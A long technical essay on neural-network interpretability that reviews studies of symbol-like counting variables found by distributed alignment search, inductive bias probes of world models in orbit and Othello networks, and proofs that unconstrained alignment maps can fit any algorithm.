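McCoy and colleagues treat the inexact match between networks and symbols as a small departure from a general format. Satchel Grant, Noah Goodman and James McClelland are more cautious. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), they trained small networks to match quantities and found variables much like those of a computer program. But the resemblance depended on the network's design, a small detail of the task and how freely they searched for it. They regard the program as a useful but probably incomplete summary of what a network learned in one narrow setting.

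### A counting task without number labels

The task comes from research on people whose language has no exact number words. The participant sees some objects and has to produce the same number of them. In the network version, the input is a start marker, between 1 and 20 object tokens, and a trigger token. The network must then produce one response token for each object, followed by an end marker. It is trained only to predict the next token and never receives a label for the number, so it has to learn from the sequences alone that quantity matters.

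The team trained GRUs, LSTMs (a related recurrent design) and small transformers, usually five copies of each. They left sequences with 4, 9, 14 and 17 objects out of training, then tested the networks on all 20 quantities and required more than 99% accuracy. This is a mild test of generalization, because a network that has handled 20 objects has already passed through 9, and only the trigger at that point is new.

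The main version of the task has three kinds of object token and a different token for responses. Another version uses one token for both objects and responses, a change that a person would hardly notice.

The team considered three programs that solve the task. The table shows their variables after each token when there are three objects.

| Program and variable | Object | Object | Object | Trigger | Response | Response | Response |
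|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down: Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Up-Up: Demo Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Up-Up: Resp Count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole history: value of the current token | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Up-Down stops when Count returns to 0, and Up-Up stops when its two counts are equal. Both also need a Phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. The third program adds up the values of all the tokens so far at every step, instead of storing a running total, and stops if the sum is 0 after the trigger.

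The three programs produce identical outputs, but swapping values between runs can distinguish them. Suppose the source input has shown three objects, and the base input has shown one object, the trigger and one response, so the base run is about to stop. Moving Count = 3 into the base run should produce three more responses. Moving Demo Count = 3 into it should produce only two, because Resp Count is already 1.

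### Searching for a variable by rotation

The team used distributed alignment search to find where a network might hold such a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) because earlier searches had to test sets of neurons one by one and assumed that each variable has its own neurons.

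That assumption fails for the adding network whose two neurons held S + 2c and S − 2c, where S is the sum of the first two numbers and c is the third. If we rotate the network's coordinates by 45 degrees, one coordinate varies only with S and the other only with c.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from examples. With Q for the rotation, the new hidden state is

$$h_{\text{new}}=Q^{-1}\big((1-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}}+D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

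D is a grid of zeros with some ones on its diagonal, which pick out the coordinates to take from the source. The rest come from the base, and Q⁻¹ undoes the rotation. For the counting networks, the procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a base sequence, a source sequence and a random step in each.
2. Compute the new hidden state and let the network continue from it.
3. Compare its output with what the program would produce after the same swap.
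4. Adjust Q to reduce the errors, without changing the network, and repeat with 10,000 training swaps.
5. Measure the IIA on fresh swaps, counting a swap as a success only if every remaining token is right.

The search chooses the rotation that best fits the program's predictions. A high score is therefore stronger evidence for the program when the same search gives a rival program a low score.

### The effect of a shared token

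The next table gives the average IIA for Count in the Up-Down program and Demo Count in the Up-Up program.

| Network and type of map | Variable | Separate response token | One shared token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | Count | 94.6% | 37.0% |
| GRU, rotation | Demo Count | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| LSTM, rotation | Count | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, rotation | Demo Count | 54.2% | 86.0% |
| GRU, linear map | Count | 99.1% | 99.1% |
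| GRU, linear map | Demo Count | 91.7% | 97.4% |

With a separate response token, both recurrent designs match Up-Down well and Up-Up badly. This is good evidence for a single count that goes up and then down, since the search for a match was equally flexible in both cases.

With one shared token, the GRU's match to Up-Down falls sharply, although its accuracy on the task does not. The LSTM still matches Up-Down, so the shared token doesn't rule out counting up and down. But Demo Count now matches the LSTM much better too, and the two programs are harder to tell apart.

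A plot of one shared-token GRU's hidden states suggested a different method. While the objects appear, the state moves along a line. At the trigger it jumps to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction, at a speed that depends on how many objects there were. The team wrote a program called Increment-Up to match this behavior. It works like a progress bar of length 20. Each response advances the bar by 4 after 5 objects and by 10 after 2 objects, so the bar is always full after the right number of responses. Even this program reached an IIA of only 58.1% with a rotation.

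They then replaced the rotation with a looser linear map, f(h) = X(h + b), where X is an invertible matrix and b shifts the state. A rotation keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so it can isolate Count only if Count varies at right angles to everything else, a restriction the linear map removes.

Suppose one neuron holds x = Count + Phase and another holds y = Phase, where Phase is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. A source with Count 3 and Phase 0 gives (3, 0), and a base with Count 0 and Phase 1 gives (1, 1). The only rotation that leaves Phase unchanged replaces the base's x with the source's and keeps the base's y. This gives (3, 1), which represents a Count of 2 instead of 3. A linear map can use x − y as a coordinate, which gives the correct result, (4, 1).

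With linear maps, Count reached 99.1% in the shared-token GRUs, but both of the Up-Up program's counts also passed 95% in the same networks. This is probably because Count equals Demo Count minus Resp Count, which a linear map can compute. Success with a linear map is therefore less informative, though not every program succeeds. Increment-Up reached only 72.2% in a GRU with separate tokens and 89.4% in one with a shared token.

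Grant, Goodman and McClelland therefore decline to say that the shared-token GRUs have separate Count and Phase variables. They say that one can recover such variables from the hidden state and change them with predictable effects on behaviour. This is enough to control a network but not to identify its algorithm.

A rotation can achieve a perfect score and still mislead researchers about what a variable is. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

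### Why the team calls these variables graded

In one LSTM with 20 hidden values, two neurons visibly track the count. Swapping both gave an IIA of only 39.9%, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. A linear map that used a single direction across all 20 neurons reached 82.6%.

Along that direction, the state moves in nearly equal steps as the objects appear. It moves one more step at the trigger, as if the trigger were another object, then moves back two steps at the first response. By contrast, the Up-Down program leaves Count unchanged at the trigger. The swaps would not have revealed this difference because the team normally took them only from time steps with object or response tokens.

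The main evidence for gradedness comes from errors in a larger GRU with separate tokens. Swaps of Count became less reliable fairly smoothly as the numbers grew larger and as the source and base counts grew further apart. In an ordinary program, replacing 2 with 17 is as reliable as replacing 2 with 3. The team calls a variable "graded" or "symbol-like" when its errors depend on its contents. They compare the pattern to size and distance effects in human number judgements, but the resemblance is loose. People find it harder to compare numbers that are close together, whereas the GRU had more trouble with numbers that were far apart.

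The team raises a less interesting explanation but does not test it. Small counts are more common in training, since every sequence passes through a count of 1 but only one in sixteen reaches 20. The data used to find the rotation has a similar imbalance. Size and distance are also hard to separate, because two counts can differ by 15 only if one of them is at least 15.

The swaps may cause some of the errors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions, including distributed alignment search, often create hidden states unlike any the network produces on its own. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers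 ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason, by activating a part of the network that is inactive on every natural input. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common such false successes are.

In simulations, Grant and colleagues found that maps which kept swapped states closer to natural ones worked better on classes left out of the search. How far the swapped states were from natural ones explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. Swaps between distant counts might well produce less natural states, which would create a distance effect even if the network used all counts in the same way. Nobody appears to have checked this for the counting networks.

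Other results suggest that some of the inexactness comes from the method. Counting GRUs with larger hidden states tended to match Up-Down better. The team speculates that two variables are more likely to lie at right angles in a larger space, as a rotation requires. Longer training made little difference, because IIA rose with task accuracy and levelled off at about the same time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that more training, larger networks or less noise might bring networks closer to exact symbols, but leave open which does.

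### The same accuracy with no running count

A recurrent network can keep a count in its hidden state and add 1 to it at each step. A transformer processes all positions layer by layer. Within a layer, each position can collect information from earlier positions, but only from the previous layer's output.

If a transformer has to compute the count at each step from the count at the step before, each layer can complete only one step. The team proved by induction that a count of t steps then needs at least t layers. Their main transformers had two layers and handled up to 20 objects, so they could not have been counting this way. The transformers could still add everything up again at each step, as in the whole-history program.

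The team worked out how this could happen in a transformer with one layer and no information about position. For each token i, the attention mechanism computes a value vector vᵢ and a strength sᵢ, then takes the weighted average

$$a=\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

All objects contribute equally to this average, and so do all responses. If objects push the output towards continuing and responses push it towards stopping, the balance shows when to stop. Adding the contribution of one extra response changes the average to

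$$a'=\frac{s_r v_r+\sum_i s_i v_i}{s_r+\sum_i s_i}$$

This should make the transformer stop one token earlier. In a simplified version of the task, such edits moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

For the two-layer transformers, the team replaced the entire first-layer state at a response token with the one from another sequence. If a running count were stored there, the output should have followed the other sequence. But in 96.4% of trials, the transformer continued its original sequence. A search for the Up-Down program's Count in the same states reached an IIA of only 12.7%.

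The whole-history program did better. Swapping the value that each token adds to the sum gave an IIA of 80.0%. The remaining errors may have come from the networks partly relying on the trigger's position, which reveals how many objects came before it. The team therefore trained other transformers with meaningless "void" tokens scattered among the objects, so that position no longer predicted the count. The IIA rose to 93.5% for these networks according to the text, although a supplementary table lists that figure under the shared-token task. More varied training data apparently led the networks to rely less on position and more on the sum.

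A running count is therefore one way to solve this task, but the task doesn't require it. The result also doesn't show that large language models can't keep a count, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can use the running total it has written as input.

### Neat states and narrow training

Grant, Goodman and McClelland caution that networks that come to match simple programs tend to do so on narrow tasks far removed from the complexity of real experience. They describe their own networks' experience as "extremely narrow" because it consists only of correct sequences from one task.

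They trace this idea to *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), in which a small recurrent network learned to predict the next letter in strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of numbered nodes, where each letter leads from one node to another. After training, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings it was given and made no mistakes on 130,000 random ones.

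With three hidden units, the network's states fell into groups that matched the nodes, though states within each group varied with the route taken to the node. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues warn that such a close match is "rather the exception than the rule". With so few units, the network has to discard most information about the route. A network with 15 units did the task just as well, but only two nodes had a single group of states. The others had several, depending on the letter that led to the node.

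Extra units spoiled the match in 1991 and improved it in 2025, probably because the two studies measured different things. The earlier study grouped hidden states by their overall similarity, so any leftover information about the route counted against the match. The later study used distributed alignment search, which sets aside information that doesn't affect the output, so the 15-unit network might well have passed a swap test.

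But leftover information can matter when the task changes. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on just 21 strings of up to eight letters, so the right prediction sometimes depended on how long the string was so far. The network learned, for instance, that a late X is never followed by T. It did this by using slightly different versions of the same state for different routes, rather than a separate counter for length. A description that treated these differences as noise would leave out how the network worked.

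McClelland (2015) makes a similar argument about language in *Capturing Gradience, Continuous Change, and Quasi-Regularity in Sound, Word, Phrase, and Meaning*. On this view, symbols and rules summarize language only approximately, and many words fit the rules only partly. "Kept" has a final "t" sound, as a regular past tense of "keep" would, but its vowel changes. "Crept", "wept" and "slept" follow the same pattern, while "beeped" is regular. A rule with a list of exceptions doesn't explain why the exceptions share so much with the rule and with each other.

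McClelland also disputes Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that "loves" contributes the same meaning wherever it occurs. Its meaning shifts in "John loves ice cream", and perhaps even between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". An earlier article, McClelland (2010), describes symbol systems as "sometimes useful approximate characterizations" of more basic processes.

The counting task has no partial exceptions like "kept", because every number obeys the rule. Even if networks are graded throughout, they should look most like programs on such a task. A high IIA for Count is therefore compatible with both McClelland's view and the symbolic one. An equally good match on a task with many partial exceptions would be more informative.

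### Whether a graded variable is still a variable

One can accept all of these results and still say that the GRU has a variable for the count. A computer stores each bit as a voltage that varies slightly, and we still call it a bit because later circuits respond the same way across that range. Symbolic theories can also allow for gradation, as in the "gradient symbol systems" that McCoy and colleagues point to, where a role can hold a blend of fillers with different weights. They add that inexactness may be useful, for instance by helping a network combine strict rules with statistical patterns.

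This reply seems right that smooth variation alone doesn't rule out a variable, since a program can have a variable that holds 5.5. Errors that grow with the number are a more serious problem, because they suggest that the GRU treats 17 differently from 3, which a symbolic algorithm would not do.

To settle this, researchers would have to remove the other possible causes of those errors. They could give each count equal weight in training both the network and the map, compare near and far swaps between numbers of similar size, and keep the swapped states close to natural ones. If the errors were then equally common at all counts, the GRU would have an ordinary variable with some noise. If they still grew smoothly with the count, the way the GRU adds or subtracts 1 would depend on the number it starts from, and Up-Down would be only an approximation.

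The 1991 study suggests another test. The Count is 5 both after 8 objects and 3 responses and after 12 objects and 7 responses. If the network uses only Count and Phase, swapping the whole hidden state between these two points should not change the output. If the output did change, the network would be using information about how it reached that Count, which the program leaves out. Neither test would answer the objection about narrowness, since all the results would still come from a single task.

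## The view that only new tasks can show general structure

One way to look beyond a single task is to give a trained network a few examples of a new task and see how it generalizes from them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and apply it to foundation models, networks trained on a large body of data so that people can adapt them to many later tasks.

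Their main example is astronomy. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's laws give the same positions and also answer other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. They do this using a small set of underlying states: the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies. A world model is a set of states that determines the answers to many questions about a domain.

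Vafa and colleagues argue that a network that has learned those states should, after a little training on a new question, generalize according to them. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats another on average across every possible rule. A few examples always fit countless rules, so the one a network learns depends on its built-in tendencies, or inductive bias. A world model also limits the rules to those that depend on the state. One can therefore ask whether the network favours those rules.

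### How the test works

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it never looks at hidden states.

1. Choose a world model, meaning a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. Generate many small datasets consistent with it. Within each dataset, the answer depends only on the state, but the link between state and answer differs from one dataset to the next.
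3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new examples.
4. Record each copy's answers on inputs that were not in its dataset.
5. Check whether those answers group the inputs as the states do.

Step 4 has no single right answer, since several rules may fit the examples. The important result is which inputs get the same answer.

When answers are 0 or 1, two scores summarize the result. If m_D(x) is the answer to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the score for respecting states is the share of cases in which two inputs with the same state get the same answer:

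$$R=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(m_D(x)=m_D(x'))\;\big|\;\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

The score for distinguishing states is the share in which two inputs with different states get different answers:

$$D\text{-score}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(m_D(x)=m_D(x'))\;\big|\;\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

In a small example, a counter starts at position 1 and can move between positions 1 and 2. The inputs are four lists of moves, and the state is the final position. There are four datasets, one for each way of labelling the two positions with 0 or 1. If the network only detects whether a list contains the move "right", it will treat "right, left" as if it ended at position 2. The table shows the network's answers.

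| Input | Final position | Labels 0, 0 | Labels 0, 1 | Labels 1, 0 | Labels 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs that end at position 1 get the same answer in two of the four datasets, and the two that end at position 2 get the same answer in all four. The score for respecting states is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Four pairs of inputs end at different positions, which makes 16 comparisons across the four datasets. "Stay" matches each position-2 input in two datasets, and "right, left" matches each in all four, for a total of 12 matches. The score for distinguishing states is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

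A perfect network would score 1 for respecting states but 0.5 for distinguishing them, because the two positions have the same label in half the datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect on both, which here turns 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.5 and 0.5. Neither score means much without the other, because on the new scale a network that gives every input the same answer scores 1 for respecting states and 0 for distinguishing them, while one that answers at random scores 0 and 1.

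### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 times the distance from the earth to the sun in either direction, and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

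The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays still.

The team then ran the inductive bias probe with 100 datasets of 100 examples. The state of a planet and its sun consists of six numbers, and each answer was a weighted sum of them. Since the answers were no longer 0 or 1, the team measured how far apart the answers to two inputs were:

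$$I(x,x')=-\mathbb{E}_D\big[(m_D(x)-m_D(x'))^2\big]$$

They compared the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The two results matched poorly, and the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Next came a question that Newton could answer and Kepler could not. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

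$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant. The team fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that used the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

To find out what law the transformer was following, the team fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. A planet's mass barely affects its path, so the transformer could not infer the mass from positions alone. But the training data included two force values from every test system, which left only the distance to vary. The team then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the transformer's predictions. It returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),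 another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three did not contain the distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law every time.

The formulas fitted to the transformer's predictions are good evidence that it did not follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it behaves as if it had a different law for each slice of data. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits its predictions, the search may well return a different bad one each time.

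The team also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without labelling these numbers as forces. Most of their predictions for the other 440 were poor. These models have long since been superseded, but the result still matters for interpreting the orbit experiment. All three could have recited Newton's law, so a network that fails to apply a law to a new question may still contain some trace of that law.

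### Ellipses would have been enough

The pretraining data was vast but narrow. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so each one followed an exact ellipse. A network that had learned only Kepler's geometry could have predicted every position, and computing forces would not have improved its predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that transformers do take this route. They first noticed that binning had damaged the original network's representation of space. Every bin starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the trained network, a linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clumps. With distances this inaccurate, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

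They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. The table shows how accurately a linear readout recovered two kinds of quantity.

| Context length | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
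| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network's hidden states encode an ellipse when it has a long context, and a force when it has only two positions, which is all that Newton's laws require. The long-context networks also predicted far ahead more accurately, so training for accurate prediction favours Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

The inductive bias probe is limited, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, because the researcher has to choose the world model. A network may fail the test for Newton's states but still have a coherent model of another kind. But the result with two positions doesn't show that the network would have passed the test. Liu and colleagues used the same sun for every orbit, so the force depended only on position, not on mass. They also relied on readouts and did not train the network on anything new.

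In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several transformers on 25 force values per orbit and measured whether the predicted forces pointed the right way, on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is a right angle off. A plain next-token model scored 0.337. A model that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how its hidden state for each body changes over time scored 0.544. When the star's mass was doubled, with no further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413. Design and training objectives clearly matter, although these figures come from one pretraining run of each model. Even the best score is low for such an easy task, since the force always points at the star and the network has the positions of both bodies.

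### Whether fine-tuning hides what a network has learned

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the structure the test is meant to detect. To check this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They froze the pretrained transformer and fitted a linear readout to a late layer. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. The neurons that had changed most now carried less information about speed and distance, but as much as before about mass.

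Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it doesn't explain the failure on the 9,000 simulated systems, whose stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass.

Their readout also has the usual weakness of a probe, since it does not show that the frozen network uses the information about force.

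Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, the pretrained networks predicted badly, and the best readout of energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised that correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answer from the fine-tuning examples. Success on a new task is therefore convincing only if a network without pretraining does worse after training on the same examples.

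Fine-tuning may also leave the old structure intact but bypass it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network never received any coordinates, yet its hidden states formed a recognizable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and added them by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. A readout fitted to the old cities also made errors nearly ten times as large on the new ones when the fine-tuning had included distances. A network trained with the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

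A failed test has at least three possible explanations: the network never learned the states, fine-tuning erased them, or fine-tuning produced a solution that doesn't use them. The distinction matters to someone who wants to know what is inside the network, because only the first explanation means that the network lacked the states before fine-tuning. It may not matter to someone who wants to adapt the network to a new problem, since the forces come out wrong in every case. Vafa and colleagues are interested in that use, and they define a foundation model as a method of learning from new data.

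### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested two domains with a finite set of states. One is a lattice, a line of up to five positions on which a counter moves left, moves right or stays. The other is Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. In the five-position lattice, the move each network rated most likely was always legal. In Othello, it was legal at least 99.2% of the time according to a supplementary table, though the main text gives about 90%.

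The next table shows the rescaled scores, where 1 is perfect. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like recurrent networks, update a running state. The last row is for a transformer fine-tuned without pretraining.

| Network | Lattice: respects states | Lattice: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
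| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

The networks' scores fell as positions were added to the lattice. In Othello, pretraining made the transformer no better at respecting states and worse at distinguishing them. Erasure during fine-tuning does not obviously explain this, because increasing the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's score for respecting states only from 0.775 to 0.714. However, the Othello test was narrow, since all its inputs came from 210 orderings of the first ten moves that reach the same board.

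Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks may group states by which next moves are legal instead of by the full board, since next-move prediction most directly requires knowing the legal moves. On the five-position lattice, a counter cannot move left from position 1 or right from position 5, but positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. The team therefore scored how well the networks distinguished states separately for pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both domains. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some wrong pieces but the right legal moves.

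Legal moves can only be part of the explanation, since 0.625 is also well short of 1. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found a neatly structured representation of the board inside an Othello network, but a network can evidently contain such a representation without relying on it to learn something new.

The team's other Othello results are harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because they show that the networks had learned something about the board that carried over to new tasks. When the team fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the board, pretraining improved accuracy in all 15 comparisons. On the question of whether black or white has more pieces, for example, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

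Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores did better on these questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But they give the correlations without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating those for accuracy from the published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), meaning that networks with better combined scores did worse. The main cause is a recurrent network with no pretraining, which answered almost at random and got a very high combined score because of the formula used, R / (1 − D-score). The correlations stay negative without it, so these results don't support the claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

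### Other models that predict the physical world

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) looked for the same gap between performance and understanding without fine-tuning. Their systems learned to control simple machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, partly by predicting their own future hidden states. The researchers compared these predictions with the hidden states that formed when the systems observed what really happened. Systems that worked from images often controlled the machine well but predicted badly. For one design, the researchers removed the parts trained to choose actions and estimate rewards, then planned using the predictions alone. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three machines.

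Training on more tasks did not close the gap. In a version of that design trained on 30 tasks, success at a task did not correlate significantly with the quality of the predictions (−0.11). This is a reason for caution when applying the theorems that link competence at many tasks to internal structure, because the structure need not be in the component built to hold it.

Results from larger models have not settled the question either. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares networks pretrained to simulate physical systems, using 60,000 aggregated measurements across different equations, starting conditions and time spans. Among networks of the same size, pretraining made results worse for 37.5% of the combinations of network design and equation. Larger pretrained networks did worse than the small baseline in a quarter of their comparisons.

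## Whether a good fit singles out one algorithm

Tests on new questions cannot show which algorithm a network follows on its original task. Researchers mostly use interchange interventions for that, but these do not always single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can pass the swap test on the same network, and that one algorithm can pass it in several subspaces. The counting networks that fitted two programs under a looser map are another example.

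Everything depends on how much freedom the alignment map has, because a flexible enough map can produce the right answers by itself.

### The hierarchical equality task

Much of this debate concerns a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the task is to decide whether this relation is the same for both pairs. For two circles and two squares, the answer is yes because both pairs match. It is also yes for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, because neither pair matches. For two circles and a star with a triangle, the answer is no because only the first pair matches.

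The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983 to study abstract thought in animals. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but other primates have not shown that they can. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a mind with symbols, and Marcus argued that ordinary networks could not learn even the simpler task of judging whether two objects are the same.

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agreed with Marcus about networks that have a separate input unit for each object or property. They then gave each object a random vector, so that every object used all the input units. Networks trained this way could judge sameness for objects that never appeared in training. Networks trained on single pairs also solved hierarchical equality with no further training.

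This behavioural result doesn't show how the networks do the task. An obvious candidate is a two-step algorithm that computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The search described earlier supports this algorithm because it found both B₁ and B₂ by rotating the hidden state.

### When the map does the computing

Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on computational explanation describes a circuit that solves the task differently. It holds two values. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit works out directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it.

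We can still convert this circuit's state into the variables of the two-step algorithm. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ then always records whether the second pair matches. The conversion is invertible, so it is a legitimate alignment map.

Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not. Then D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which converts to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. Now replace B₁ with its value from an input whose first pair does not match, which is 0. Converting back sets D₁ to 0. D₂ must differ from D₁ because B₂ = 0, so D₂ becomes 1. The circuit outputs yes, as the two-step algorithm does for two mismatched pairs.

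Every swap of this kind succeeds, so the IIA is 100%. But overwriting D₁ alone never changes the output. The swaps succeed because the conversion calculates the new answer and writes it into D₂.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is always possible if there are no limits on the map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

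1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

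Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an invertible map with an IIA of 100%.

The second assumption excludes some networks, such as the adding network that computes b + c first and so gives some different inputs the same hidden state. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the assumption, and they argue that trained networks come close.

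To see how the proof works, take a network that adds three digits and can output any whole number from −50 to 50. Consider an algorithm that nobody would propose: first compute R = a + 2b, then output R − b + c. The result is always a + b + c, so the algorithm is correct. The map that makes it fit works as follows:

1. Give each hidden state a code made of several numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input. Use one of these numbers as the slot for R. The slot determines R because it determines a and b.
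2. Move the R slot from (4, 5, 6) into the code for (1, 2, 3). The result mixes numbers from two inputs, so it is not the code for any real input. The map is therefore free to convert it into any hidden state that is not already in use.
3. Work out what the algorithm predicts. R is 14 for (4, 5, 6), so the output should be 14 − 2 + 3 = 15. Choose an unused hidden state that makes the network output 15.
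4. Do the same for every other swap.

There are always enough unused hidden states, because inputs and swaps can be listed one by one, while hidden states are made of real numbers and are too numerous to list. The finished map is a look-up table of the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes little more than its ability to output 15 given a suitable hidden state.

### Untrained networks that pass

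The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone would find one in practice, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the search with three kinds of map. The first used the neurons as they are, the second was a rotation, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated non-linear maps.

They first trained a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the two-step algorithm fitted the first layers well and the third layer much worse. With the non-linear map, it fitted every layer nearly perfectly. Whether the network appears to have finished using B₁ and B₂ by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map.

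Then they tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. The task has only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

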